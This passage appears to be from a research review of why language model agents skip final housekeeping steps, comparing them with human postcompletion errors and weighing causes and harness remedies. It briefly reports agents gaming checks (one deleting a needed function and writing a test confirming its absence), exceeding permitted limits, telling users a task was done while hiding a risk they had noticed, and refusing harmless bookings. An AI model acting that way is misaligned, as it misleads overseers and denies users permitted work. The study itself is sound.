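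Ticket quality varied widely between models. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated 52.7% of Kimi K2.5's tickets as having enough information for the next person, compared with 92.1% of its own, though it wasn't shown which model had written each ticket.

### Doing too much after the fix

Some agents fail because they keep working after they have done everything necessary. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 faults in live applications, such as too few database connections in a chat service. Each run lasted up to an hour. To pass, the agent had to restore the service while traffic continued, and its repair had to be safe, which meant, among other things, that the repair survived a restart and the agent changed only what it was allowed to change.

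Fu and colleagues had a reference solution for each task, a small set of actions. Agents took all of those actions in 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with usable records, but 672 of these runs still failed. In 340 of them, the only problem was that the service hadn't recovered when the agent declared the job finished. Another 329 runs failed a safety check, and Fu and colleagues describe the agents in these runs as "undoing their own success".

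They also tracked what agents did once the full fix was in place:

| After the full fix | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent made no further change | 638 | 69.6% |
| Agent made a further change | 931 | 53.0% |
| Agent declared the job finished within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| Agent declared it finished after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Agent declared it finished after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

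Continuing to make changes was the more common behaviour, and runs where agents did this had a lower pass rate, but that doesn't show that the extra changes caused the failures. An agent that can see the service still has problems has good reason to keep working, and its run is also more likely to fail. Fu and colleagues controlled for differences between tasks by comparing runs of the same task. On 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action did better than those that took at least five minutes. The average difference across the tasks was 20 percentage points. However, runs of the same task can still differ before the last correct action.

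The 329 unsafe runs only partly support the description. In 38 of them, the agent fixed the limit on database connections and later raised it above the permitted maximum, which clearly undid a correct repair. In the largest group, of 145 runs, the agent moved a maintenance window to a second time that was "still unsafe". If the earlier time was unsafe too, the agent did not undo a correct repair in those runs.

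The 340 runs that ended before the service recovered are premature terminations, even those that look like dropped clean-up. In many of them, the agent didn't clear a backlog or duplicate records that the fault had left behind. Deleting the duplicates was part of the main goal rather than housekeeping, because the service couldn't meet its targets until they were gone.

The two kinds of failure were about equally common, and all of these agents had taken the correct actions. If agents generally tended to stop at the first sign of success, that would explain the early endings but not the extra changes. Chen and colleagues also found agents that continued for too long, but on tasks that the agents couldn't complete. Without the ticket, agents that had seen enough to know that a lasting obstacle blocked them made 39 more tool calls on average.

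Too much clean-up can also do damage. In 115 of Yuan and colleagues' runs, agents broke tests that had been passing. One of these agents, using Kimi K3, deleted a function that the program still needed. It then wrote a test that checked only whether the function was gone, and the test passed.

### Steps before and after the main goal

To judge whether it matters that a step comes after the main goal, one needs to compare it with a similar step before the goal. BABA-Bench records how far into a run agents first acted without permission, but it doesn't match those failures with similar steps after the goal.

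Xu and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison between steps that come before a change and steps that come after it. One version of the system prompt required agents to look at the documentation before making their first change, and another required them to read back the result afterwards. On the second task, only 4% of agents followed the instruction to look first, while 92% followed the instruction to check afterwards.

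The two steps aren't well matched, though. Nearly all the agents (98%) had looked at the documentation during the first task and could reasonably have thought they didn't need to look again. One agent in a run without either instruction wrote that it could search the documentation again but already knew the format. An agent that thinks this way has chosen to skip the step rather than forgotten it. The same reason doesn't apply to reading back, because each task creates a new event that the agent hasn't seen.

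Another possible source of data is *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), which turns written procedures into checks that a program can run on a trace. Anand and colleagues used it to build 285 tasks in six domains, from manuals that can be more than 50 pages long. A check can require a particular tool call, forbid one, or require two calls in a certain order. In their example, an employee requests a monitor that is in stock. The agent must look at the inventory before assigning someone to fetch the monitor, and must not create a purchase order.

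Checks like these could detect both omissions and unnecessary actions, and the rules about order specify where some steps belong relative to others. But the checks don't mark which call achieves the main goal. In the monitor example, it is presumably the call that assigns someone to fetch the monitor, but a person would have to decide this for each task. One could then sort the failed checks for required calls into those due before the goal and those due after it.

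Sorting the failures would still not produce comparable rates. Long manuals also make the condition about knowledge harder to meet, because an agent may never have noticed a rule on page 40. The steps being compared would need to be similar in difficulty and importance. Otherwise, the comparison would have the same weakness as the one between looking at the documentation and reading back.

None of these datasets includes omission rates for matched steps before and after the main goal, such as making and deleting the temporary copy in the database upgrade.

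## Four possible causes in language model agents

An agent might upgrade the database but leave the copy of the customer data on the disk for at least four reasons. The instruction to delete the copy may have lost influence as other text filled the context window. The successful test may have prompted the agent to write its closing message. Training may have taught the agent to leave out steps that earned no reward. Or the agent may have decided that it shouldn't delete the file. Several of these reasons could apply to the same run. The available studies support parts of each explanation, but none directly tests any of the explanations on postcompletion steps.

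### The instruction loses influence

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each new token it calculates weights over all the earlier ones, a process called *attention*, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the result. Each set of weights adds up to one, so every new command and test result competes with the original instruction for a share. Three premises lead from this to a dropped step:

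1. The instruction is still in the context window when the step comes due. Anyone with the full trace can check this.
2. The instruction's effect on the agent's next action shrinks as other text accumulates. Researchers have tested this, with mixed results.
3. By the end of the work, the effect is too small to produce the step, although it would have been large enough earlier. For housekeeping steps this is conjecture.

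The main objection is that an instruction in the prompt is as readable at the hundredth step as at the first, whereas in the human accounts a goal loses activation as time passes or when the main goal is met. This objection isn't decisive, because a model can have access to a rule without following it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) separates the ability to retrieve a constraint from whether the constraint still governs behaviour. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) enforces its safety rule with separate software, because the prompt states the rule near the start and tens of thousands of tokens can follow before the rule matters.

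*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks like a loss of influence. The researchers gave agents office tasks in which two harmless facts on different screens combine into a risk. One task was to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One screen showed that Mei was pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another showed that the hot tub was at 40 °C. The researchers paused an agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the last page, where one click would confirm the booking, and asked whether it should go ahead. In the harmful tasks, the agent answered "stop" 29% to 45% of the time when the health fact was on the record in front of it, but only 2% to 14% of the time when it had read the fact several screens earlier in an email.

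However, the agent kept only the two previous screenshots, and it saw the emails only as images. By the last page it probably could no longer read the email, so the first premise does not hold for these runs. They are similar to runs in which the harness has removed the line about deleting the copy.

In a better test from the same study, Zhou and colleagues added the warning about Mei to the user's instruction, which stayed in the context as text for the whole run. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek then made the harmful booking in 7.4% of runs, compared with 78.0% when the facts appeared only on screen. An instruction from the start of the run therefore still had a strong effect 10 to 12 steps later. But a health warning is more striking than a request to tidy up. When the user stated a spending limit instead, the agent broke it in 61.0% of runs, possibly because the limit had less influence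 or because the agent treated it as negotiable.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested longer conversations and included a rule about how responses should end. The agent read a file of eight formatting rules at the second turn, worked on a simulated server fault, and then wrote a long incident report. One rule required every response to begin with "STATUS:", another required it to end with "[AUDIT-OK]", and a third prohibited bullet points. The table shows how often the report followed each rule when Gamage requested it at turn 5 and at turn 25.

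| Model | Opening marker, turn 5 / turn 25 | Closing marker, turn 5 / turn 25 | No bullet points, turn 5 / turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 73% / 20% |
| Nemotron 120B | 57% / 100% | 43% / 87% | 77% / 63% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 100% / 100% | 47% / 33% | 60% / 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Three of the four models followed the prohibition less often in longer conversations, but compliance with the two requirements did not clearly decline. Qwen's rate for the closing marker varied between 23% and 47% with no steady trend. A housekeeping step is a requirement, so this counts against the idea that models drop such steps more often as conversations get longer. Mittal argued that added work most reduces compliance with instructions about the end of a reply, but that pattern doesn't appear here either.

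Gamage acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The agent had to write the markers in every response, so each earlier response served as a reminder. A housekeeping step is usually due only once, and the agent's earlier work contains no reminder to delete the copy.

Qwen's results also include one of the most closely matched comparisons yet of a required first step and a required last step. At every length, Qwen always wrote the opening marker but left the closing marker out of more than half of its reports. Nemotron also usually missed the closing marker more often than the opening one, while Mistral and Gemma showed no real difference. Two short markers are far easier to compare than copying and deleting a file. But the markers are formatting rather than actions, and the closing one ends a report that is itself the main task, so a model that cut its report short would also miss it.

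In Gamage's data, failures rose with the amount of text in the context, and the number of turns had no measurable additional effect. This fits competition for attention better than fading over time. The kind of text also mattered. Adding 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools made two other models break more rules, but neutral descriptions of at least the same length produced only 38% of that effect in one model and none in the other.

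Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested whether a plan loses influence inside the model. They had agents write a plan for a household task in a text-based game, then replayed each run with and without the exchange containing the plan. At every step, they measured the difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions, with 0 meaning no difference. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the next.

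This doesn't show that the model forgot its plan. The agent's first action followed from the plan and appeared in both versions, so the version without the plan still contained some of the plan's information. In Qwen3, the difference grew over the run. The early drop in Llama is also too fast to explain why an agent would remember to test the database but forget to delete the copy, unless later steps depend on something other than the plan.

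A separate test by Mehta and Datta suggests that they do. When the harness kept only the standing instructions and the four latest messages, success fell from 56.7% to 22.0%. Keeping the plan as well didn't help (20.7%). In both cases the agents had lost the earlier record of what they had seen and done, which may matter more than the plan for knowing what is left.

Accumulating text does not fully explain why models omit steps. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) asked models to write out a route through a maze with locked doors, and they mostly failed by leaving out necessary actions, such as collecting a key. A mistake at step 5 was much more likely on an 80-step route than on a 20-step one, although the model had written no more by that point. These were single responses without tools, but they show that models also omit steps in the middle of a task, for reasons unrelated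 to how much they have already written.

If agents skip the deletion because its instruction has lost influence, they should skip it more often when more text separates the two, and less often when the instruction is repeated just before the deletion is due. They should also be just as likely to skip a step that is due late in the work but before the main goal is reached.

### The completion signal triggers a learned ending

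A language model ends its output in the same way as it produces everything else. It gives a score to every token it could write next, and one of those tokens marks the end of the text. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical description of these systems, includes this end token in the vocabulary with all the others. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) expresses the moment of stopping as a margin:

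margin = score of the end token − highest score of any other token

A model that always picks the highest-scoring token stops as soon as the margin becomes positive. The study measured this in recurrent networks, but the definition applies to any model that picks tokens this way. Many systems instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different endings.

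The important choice usually comes shortly before the end token. After the test query succeeds, the model can begin either a command to delete the copy or a summary of the work. If it begins the summary, it will naturally finish with the end token, which ends the run. If the model began the summary 20% of the time, about 20 in every 100 runs would leave the copy on the disk, even with identical prompts. The omission would be intermittent, as it is in people, even though the model had lost no information.

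This explanation has four premises:

1. The model predicts its ending as it predicts any other output. This follows from how language models work.
2. In training, signs of success often came just before a summary and the end of the text. This is plausible, but the studies here don't measure how often it happened.
3. A completion signal therefore makes the ending more likely. There is indirect evidence for this.
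4. The effect is strong enough to displace a step that the prompt still requires. This is conjecture.

*The Illusion of Friendship* (2026), an ethics paper, asserts that complete answers in training data often end with summaries or concluding phrases, which makes the end token likely after such text. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) reviews research showing that training can make models stop too early or too late. Some translation systems gave too much probability to short outputs, while image-captioning models trained on long captions continued after covering everything relevant.

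A pattern in the conversation can also lead an agent to stop early. Anthropic's developer guide *Handling stop reasons* warns that Claude sometimes ends its turn with an empty response right after a tool result. One cause it lists is that the developer always adds text after tool results. Claude then follows the pattern by ending its turn there, whether or not the work is finished.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) shows how strongly recent context can determine an agent's next action. The researchers replaced the task description in partly completed tasks with "xxxx" and told the agent it could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of responses in a household game and 94.6% in a simulated shop. In the household game, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next action, such as putting down an object after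 carrying it to a shelf, and 28.9% of the time when there was still a choice to make.

They also fine-tuned seven models on successful runs with complete task descriptions. Attention to the task description tended to fall during training, while attention to the latest observation rose. The models also became more likely to repeat a recorded action after the researchers had swapped in a different task that made the action wrong. One model restated that it had to put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

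If a passing test suggests writing a summary as strongly as a shelf suggests putting down a book, the agent could stop without considering the line about deleting the copy. That line would then have had little influence on the choice from the start, rather than losing influence during the run. But Liu and colleagues studied cues to act, not cues to stop, so applying their findings to stopping is an inference.

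The main objection is that agents often continue after reaching their goal. Most of the coding agents that Goel and colleagues studied kept editing after their own tests had passed. *DyCon* (2026) found that reasoning models also continue after finding the right answer. For one model, the right answer typically first appeared about a third of the way through its reasoning. However, a model may not yet have identified the answer as right at that point, and no outside result confirms it.

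*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. It tested models in simulated houses, on tasks such as turning on a lamp. The agent saw only a camera view and had to finish by submitting a report. When the report was correct, the agent had submitted it an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching the goal, depending on the model. But InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal state in 399 runs and never submitted a report in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around the house.

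Those 201 runs look like postcompletion errors, since the report was required and the lamp was already on, although in one of the eight types of task the report was itself the goal. The agent may not have known the lamp was on, because the software never confirmed that an action had worked. These agents missed the last step because they kept going, which is the opposite of what a learned ending predicts. Other agents stopped without any sign of success. For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed closely, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress.

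A learned ending can include the housekeeping. If most training runs ended with a passing test, a clean-up and then a summary, the passing test would prompt the clean-up, much as each step in a practised human routine cues the next. The explanation therefore depends on how often each kind of ending occurred in training.

#### Reading progress from a model's internal activity

Direct evidence would come from the model's internal activity just after the test succeeds. Researchers look for such evidence with a *probe*, a small program trained to predict some property from that activity. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict which tenth of a mathematical solution a model had reached. The best probe for each of three small models was right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Accuracy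 fell to between 13% and 25% on solutions longer than those used in training. The predictions may also have reflected the length of the text so far rather than progress towards an answer.

A probe's high score can be misleading. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a probe of a robot-control model predicted task progress almost perfectly (R² = 0.95). But its output barely changed when the researchers changed the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple and kept the images the same, so it was probably tracking the scene's appearance regardless of the task. Retraining made the probe respond to the instruction, but R² fell to 0.33.

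Information about later steps seems harder to find. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a probe of an agent navigating a simple environment predicted the next action 66.5% of the time, but the best result for the next five actions together was 7.3%. None of these probes tests for an intention to stop or distinguishes "the main goal is met" from "every required step is done". An agent that drops a housekeeping step would have to confuse these two conditions or fail to act on the difference.

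If a learned ending causes the omissions, they should cluster immediately after a clear completion signal, and agents should do the same step more reliably when it comes before the signal. Delaying or hiding the signal should also reduce omissions, even if the amount of text stays the same.

### Training rewards only the outcome

Developers train many agents by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the outputs in high-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the method, uses the example of a code patch that is tested. The score depends only on whether the patch passes, not on how the model produced it.

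Such training could teach an agent to drop housekeeping steps if four things are true:

1. The reward depends on the final result. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, describes this as a common approach because it is cheap and reliable.
2. The program that calculates the reward doesn't check the housekeeping. This varies between tasks, but it is likely wherever the score comes only from tests of the main result.
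3. Longer runs earn less. The same survey lists rewards based on length among those in wide use, though mainly to shorten reasoning rather than to reduce the number of actions.
4. The agent carries the habit over to tasks whose instructions require the step. This is conjecture.

A simple example shows how small the incentive can be. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for a working database and loses 0.01 for each step:

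reward = 1 (if the upgrade works) − 0.01 × number of steps

A run that upgrades and tests the database in ten steps earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If the agent also deletes the copy and writes the log entry, it takes twelve steps and earns 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Training favours the shorter run, although the operator would prefer the longer one.

Some training methods magnify the 0.02 difference. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each of several attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward and, in its usual form, dividing by the standard deviation. With only these two runs, the average is 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the shorter run scores +1 and the longer one −1. If the group also contained a failed ten-step run with a reward of −0.10, the scores would be about +0.73, +0.69 and −1.41, and training would encourage both successful runs almost equally. The pressure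 to drop housekeeping is therefore strongest once the model almost always succeeds at the main task.

The argument depends on the penalty per step. Without it, both successful runs earn 1, so training doesn't favor either. The agent might still stop doing the housekeeping during training, since the reward doesn't depend on it, but the reward wouldn't favor skipping it.

By the same arithmetic, training should preserve a check that carries a penalty of 0.01 if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. Reading back a calendar change can easily do that, but deleting the temporary copy never makes the upgrade more likely to work. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Models trained to judge whether a piece of work was correct, and rewarded only for the final judgement, also got better at locating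 the first mistake, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on records of agent tasks. The gains were smaller than in mathematics, which the paper attributes to a looser link between the final judgement and any particular step.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a reward like the one in the example, equal to the value of the final medical decision minus a penalty for every question asked. It warns that such a reward can favour procedures that are "inexpensive but unreliable", such as deciding after a single question. *VeriCUA* (2026) addresses a related problem in training a model to check other agents' work. A reward for correct verdicts gives the same score whether or not the model investigated first, so the researchers added a separate term for investigating. Neither example involves a housekeeping step, which an agent rewarded only for its result has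 no reason to do, even if that result is perfectly reliable.

Scores based on results miss procedural failures in tests of finished agents. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned a perfect score, and found at least one broken procedural rule in 48 of them. One of the rules broken most often was a trivial ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. In the patient cases that Vasudevan and colleagues studied, almost half of the successful runs on hard cases broke a rule. A reward based on such scores would overlook these failures, though the figures don't show that training caused them.

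Coding agents are the main evidence against this explanation. They rarely leave debugging code in their finished work, and many add tests or documentation after the fix, although both habits take extra steps and would earn nothing under the reward in the example. Their developers may have used different rewards, perhaps ones that also scored how clean the code is. The agents may also have learned these habits from human programmers' work. Either would explain why coding agents tidy up their code, but we couldn't infer from it how they treat a file on a server or an entry in a log.

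Outcome-only reward also does not by itself explain why the error comes specifically *after* the main goal, because the reward in the example also discourages the agent from copying the customer data before the upgrade. Copying lowers the reward by 0.01 too, and it raises the expected reward only if it rescues enough failed upgrades to make up for that. If outcome-only reward is the cause, agents should skip unrewarded steps wherever they occur and keep the checks that improve the rewarded result. Scoring a type of housekeeping step during training should also make agents do it more reliably.

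### The agent decides against the step

The agent may also have considered the deletion and decided against it, perhaps because it judged the step optional or doubted that it had permission to delete customer data. This explanation applies only if the agent took the instruction into account and skipped the step because it had a reason not to follow it. Researchers have seen agents decline legitimate actions, but the idea that this accounts for many missing housekeeping steps is conjecture.

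Training an agent to avoid unrequested actions could also make it hesitate to delete something or notify customers when the operator has asked it to. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tests whether agents make changes that nobody asked for. The faults it lists include taking an irreversible or outward-facing step, such as publishing or sending something, when the user has only asked a question.

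Some models hold back more than they should. *SEAM* paired each hazardous task with a harmless version, such as the same spa booking with the water at a safe temperature. Claude Opus 5 ended between 24% and 33% of the harmless tasks without confirming the booking, depending on its reasoning setting. It declined the main action rather than a later one, but the same caution could stop an agent from deleting a file.

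Permission is less of a problem when the procedure names the step. *HINTBench* (2026) classifies an agent as exceeding its authority if it books a hotel when the user asked only for a comparison. If the user asked for a booking and the agent skips the final price check, the paper classifies the error as an incomplete procedure. The operator in the database example explicitly asked for the deletion, so skipping it is an incomplete procedure unless the agent had some other reason to hold back.

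The standard in *AgentAbstain* (2026) could help tell a decision from a lapse. It counts an agent as having declined an action only if the agent raises the issue before acting, for example by asking a question or saying that it can't proceed. A technical error that ends the run doesn't count. This standard would cover an agent that asks whether the operator still needs the copy, but it would miss one that quietly decides to keep it.

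The closing message isn't a reliable record of such decisions. In *SEAM*, a later version of DeepSeek noted the danger in its reasoning in 81% to 87% of the runs where it made a harmful booking, but it usually told the user only that the task was done. Anyone reading only that message would have concluded that the agent had overlooked the risk. The recorded reasoning is better evidence, though Zhou and colleagues caution that it may not reflect what produced the action.

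If agents skip steps out of caution, they should mostly skip those that are irreversible or affect other people, and they should skip fewer when given explicit permission. Writing the log entry destroys nothing, so an agent that keeps the copy but reliably updates the log is probably being cautious. Caution can't easily explain why an agent would neither delete the copy nor update the log.

### Which causes would make it the same error?

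An agent's omission could be analogous to the human error in *behaviour*, in *mechanism*, or both. The behaviour would be analogous if agents sometimes leave out a step they know, and do so more often when the step comes after the main goal than when a comparable step comes before it. The mechanism would also be analogous if a similar process produced that pattern, but a different process could produce it too.

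A decision to keep the copy is neither, because it isn't a slip.

An outcome-only reward explains how an agent might acquire a habit, but it isn't enough for either kind of analogue. By itself, it gives the agent equal reason to skip precautions that come before the goal is reached. If the habit became so strong that the agent never deleted the copy, it would resemble the two participants whom Li and colleagues excluded because they never cleaned the doughnut machine. The reward could still contribute to a real analogue by producing a learned ending that contains no housekeeping.

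If instructions lose influence as text accumulates, an agent that has worked for a long time would be more likely to miss any remaining step, including one it needs for the main goal. This would resemble forgetting in general and justify comparing agents with people who fail to act on a delayed intention, but it wouldn't explain why finishing the main task should make missed steps more likely.

Of the four explanations, a learned ending would best justify comparing the agents' behaviour to the human error, because only in that explanation does reaching the main goal itself make the omission more likely. Whether the mechanism is also similar depends on which account of the human error is right. In Byrne and Bovair's model, the remaining step loses support when the main goal is met. With a learned ending, the instruction could influence the agent as much as before, but the agent would still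 stop because the closing summary had become more likely than the deletion. That is closer to Botvinick and Plaut's network, which slipped into familiar sequences, although they never tested it on a postcompletion step.

To claim that the mechanism Byrne and Bovair proposed is at work in agents, researchers would have to show that the instruction's influence drops when the completion signal arrives, and that the drop is larger than the same amount of ordinary text would cause.

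## What prevents the omission in people and in agents

Developers can try to stop an agent from dropping its last steps by reminding it when those steps are due, rearranging the procedure so that they no longer come last, or using software to give it one step at a time. Psychologists have tested reminders and rearrangement on people, with fairly clear results. The evidence on agents is much weaker, because almost none of it concerns housekeeping steps.

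### Reminding people at the right moment

In *Cue effectiveness in mitigating postcompletion errors in a routine procedural task*, Chung and Byrne (2008) tested two kinds of reminder in the Phaser game, where players forget to switch off the Tracker after destroying a ship. According to Li and colleagues, a moving cue just before the step eliminated the error. A static cue earlier in the task had no reliable effect.

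The two cues differed in both timing and movement, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Li and colleagues emphasise the timing, while Ratwani and Trafton conclude that a cue has to be very hard to miss.

Ratwani and Trafton built a reminder that appeared only when someone seemed about to forget. Thirty students filled orders for ships on a computer. The last step was to click a button that completed the contract, and on some trials addition problems interrupted the students just before that step. For half of the students, the computer estimated the probability of an error from their eye movements. If the estimate reached 75%, a large red arrow pointed to the button.

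| Trials | Errors without the arrow | Errors with the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Interrupted | 17.8% | 3.3% |
| Uninterrupted | 1.1% | 0% |

The arrow appeared only 13.9% of the times the step was due. Ratwani and Trafton argue that this is better than a permanent cue, which can annoy people, clutter the screen and eventually go unnoticed. The students with the arrow made three errors. In two cases the arrow hadn't appeared, and in the third the student missed the step anyway. Ratwani and Trafton had told these students to expect an arrow, which may have made them more careful, but that probably can't explain such a large difference.

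These results suggest that people know the step and need only a reminder. They don't show why people forget it, because a well-timed cue should help whether the step lost support once the main goal was met or was only ever weakly linked to the step before it.

### Reminding an agent

The simplest reminder for an agent is a line in its instructions. Anthropic's prompting guide for its Claude 4 models warns that they sometimes create temporary files while coding, and suggests telling them to "clean up these files by removing them at the end of the task". The guide doesn't report how well this works.

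An agent gets this line before it starts work, so its timing resembles that of the static cue in the Phaser game. But the line also stays in the prompt, and such standing instructions can be effective, as Xu and colleagues found when they told agents to read back their changes. Some agents still skipped that check, and for postcompletion errors it matters more whether a later reminder would work on them.

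A harness could add such a reminder just after the test result arrives, but there is little evidence that this would help much. Mittal's closing reminder had only a small average effect on its own and sometimes lowered compliance in prompts with several instructions.

### A check when the agent tries to stop

A harness can also wait until the agent tries to end the run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach a check called a *Stop hook*, which runs when the agent has finished responding. Anthropic's documentation describes how the check can send the agent back to work. For the database upgrade, it could operate like this:

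1. The test query succeeds and the model writes its closing message.
2. The harness runs a script that looks for the temporary copy and the log entry.
3. If the copy is still there or the entry is missing, the script blocks the stop and gives a reason, such as "the temporary copy is still on the disk".
4. The model receives the reason and continues working.
5. When the model tries to stop again, the script runs again.

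The user can have another model, rather than a script, judge whether the work is complete. In an experimental version, a second agent inspects the files. A hook can also give more general guidance, such as Anthropic's example, "run the test suite before finishing".

A check that the agent can't pass could keep the agent running forever, so Claude Code ends the turn after hooks have sent the agent back eight times in a row. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool. The check doesn't run if the user interrupts the agent or if an error in the connection to the model ends the turn.

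A stop check is the closest agent equivalent of the red arrow, because both come when the error is about to happen. The harness's task is easier because it doesn't have to predict an omission from indirect signs. The closing message shows that the agent is stopping, and the harness can check whether the file is still on disk. None of the agent studies described so far tested a stop check, so its effect on housekeeping steps is unknown.

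How much a successful stop check reveals about the cause of the omission depends on its wording. A message that names the temporary copy would also help an agent that had never planned to delete it. If the message is only a general question about whether any required steps remain, and the agent then deletes the copy, it could still use the original instruction and probably had no objection to following it. That would be consistent with an instruction that had lost influence or with a learned habit of ending there. If the agent instead replies that it kept the copy in case the operator needed it, it had decided against deleting it.

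### Moving the step before the goal

In a 2006 study summarised by Li and colleagues, Byrne and Davis gave some players of a game praise for good performance, others reports of poor performance, and others retraining. Errors became less common with practice in every group, but none of these measures reliably reduced them further than practice alone. Only moving the game's last step ahead of the goal eliminated the error.

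Neither praise or criticism nor retraining made a detectable difference to whether players forgot the Tracker. Praise or criticism should have helped if players weren't trying, and retraining should have helped if they didn't know the step. The results fit the view that the error is a slip, although a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

The rearrangement's success fits Byrne and Bovair's theory that an unmet main goal keeps the remaining steps active. But if players couldn't finish the new version of the game without doing the step, nobody could have left it out, whatever normally causes the omission. In that case, the result is good evidence that the rearrangement prevents the omission, but it only weakly supports the theory.

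Emphatic wording is the closest equivalent to a reprimand in an agent's prompt. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) rewrote business procedures using words such as MUST and SHALL, which technical standards use to mark strict requirements. In their early experiments, adding these words alone made almost no difference. They then also specified the exact tool for each step, the thresholds for each decision and what to do in unusual cases. With those changes, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, rose from 61% to 83%.

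The clearer wording also made shortcuts more common. The share of DeepSeek's correct answers that came from runs with fewer than half the expected tool calls rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. Schabert and Peters suggest that the more explicit text let the model infer answers without doing the work.

#### Rearranging the database upgrade

It isn't enough to move the deletion in the database upgrade to just before the test, because the operator needs the copy if the test fails. What the operator can move is the goal, by keeping the database closed to users until the housekeeping is done:

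1. Close the database to users and copy the customer data to a temporary file.
2. Upgrade the database.
3. Confirm that the upgraded database works.
4. Delete the temporary copy.
5. Record the change in the log.
6. Reopen the database.

The main goal is now a working database that people can use, and the agent reaches it only at step 6. A cash machine that returns the card before releasing the money works the same way.

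However, the test still succeeds at step 3. An agent that tends to write its closing message after a successful test might stop there, leaving the copy on the disk and the database closed. This would be premature termination rather than a postcompletion error, and it would do more immediate harm. But someone would notice the closed database within minutes, whereas a leftover file can go unnoticed for months.

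A safer design combines steps 3 to 5 in a single command that runs the test, deletes the copy only if the test passes, writes the log entry and then reports the result. The agent doesn't see the completion signal until the housekeeping is done. This is more like the cash machines that Ratwani and Trafton mention, where customers swipe their card without letting go of it and so can't leave it in the machine.

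A gradual loss of influence would poorly explain the original omissions if agents reliably deleted the copy in the six-step version but not in the original, with about the same amount of text before the deletion in both. We would learn nothing about the cause from the single command, because the agent would no longer do the step itself.

Ratwani and Trafton note that redesigning the systems people use is often impractical, since changing one part of a cockpit system or a nuclear control room can mean replacing the whole system and retraining everyone who uses it. Changing an agent's procedure may take only a new script or a few edited lines. But some steps have to stay where they are. For example, an agent can't truthfully tell customers that the upgrade is finished until it is.

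### Handing out one step at a time

Software can also keep track of the procedure for the agent. Schabert and Peters tested this in 15,475 trials on 13 business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods and detecting referral fraud. Four models received each procedure either in full in the system prompt or one step at a time from a server, which waited for the model to report a result before releasing the next step.

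They counted a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools:

adherence = share of runs in which (expected tools called ÷ expected tools) ≥ 0.5

By this measure, adherence rose for every model, from 76% to 95% for the smallest, Ministral 3 8B, and from 95% to 99% for the most capable, Kimi K2.5. The effect was especially clear in a procedure for verifying business customers. When the prompt contained the whole text, 34 of Kimi's 71 correct answers came from runs that fell short of the threshold, compared with none of its 54 correct answers when it received one step at a time.

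When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool instead of half, the result reversed for two of the models:

| Model | At least half the tools: whole procedure | At least half the tools: one step at a time | Every tool: whole procedure | Every tool: one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 87% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 83% |

Subtracting the stricter figure from the looser one gives the share of runs in which the agent called at least half of the tools but not all of them. This share rose from about 5% to 15% for GLM and from about 6% to 16% for Kimi. Step-by-step delivery seems to have prevented agents from skipping most of a procedure, but it left more runs in which they skipped a smaller part.

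Some or all of those gaps may not be real. The benchmark doesn't list which tools each task requires, so Schabert and Peters made their own lists. For two procedures with many branches, they used the tools that most correct runs had called when the model had the whole text, which favours whole-text delivery. When they derived the lists from correct step-by-step runs instead, whole-text delivery looked worse by a similar margin. Only two of the twelve procedures in this analysis allowed a list that didn't depend on either condition, and Schabert and Peters conclude that the data can't support the stricter measure.

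The looser measure provides almost no evidence about postcompletion errors, because an agent that calls nine of ten expected tools and omits the last still counts as following the procedure. The measure also ignores the order of the calls, and the study doesn't report where in the procedure agents skipped steps. The missing tools could belong to housekeeping steps, early checks or branches that the task didn't need.

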